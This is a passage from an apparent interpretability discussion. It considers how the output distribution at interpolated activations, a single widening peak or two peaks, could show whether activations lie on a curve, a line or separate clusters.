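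If the values instead lie along a straight line, a suitable choice of scores can move the distribution from one value to the next without changing its width. For example, if the score for value y at position x is xy/s² − y²/(2s²), the distribution is Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation s at every point on the path. If the activations form separate clusters, the midpoint is more likely to give two peaks, one at each endpoint. A single peak that widens in the middle would therefore be better evidence of a curve than an abrupt change of answer. Later layers could also change the width for other reasons, so the test would need the same measurement along straight segments through the intermediate centroids.
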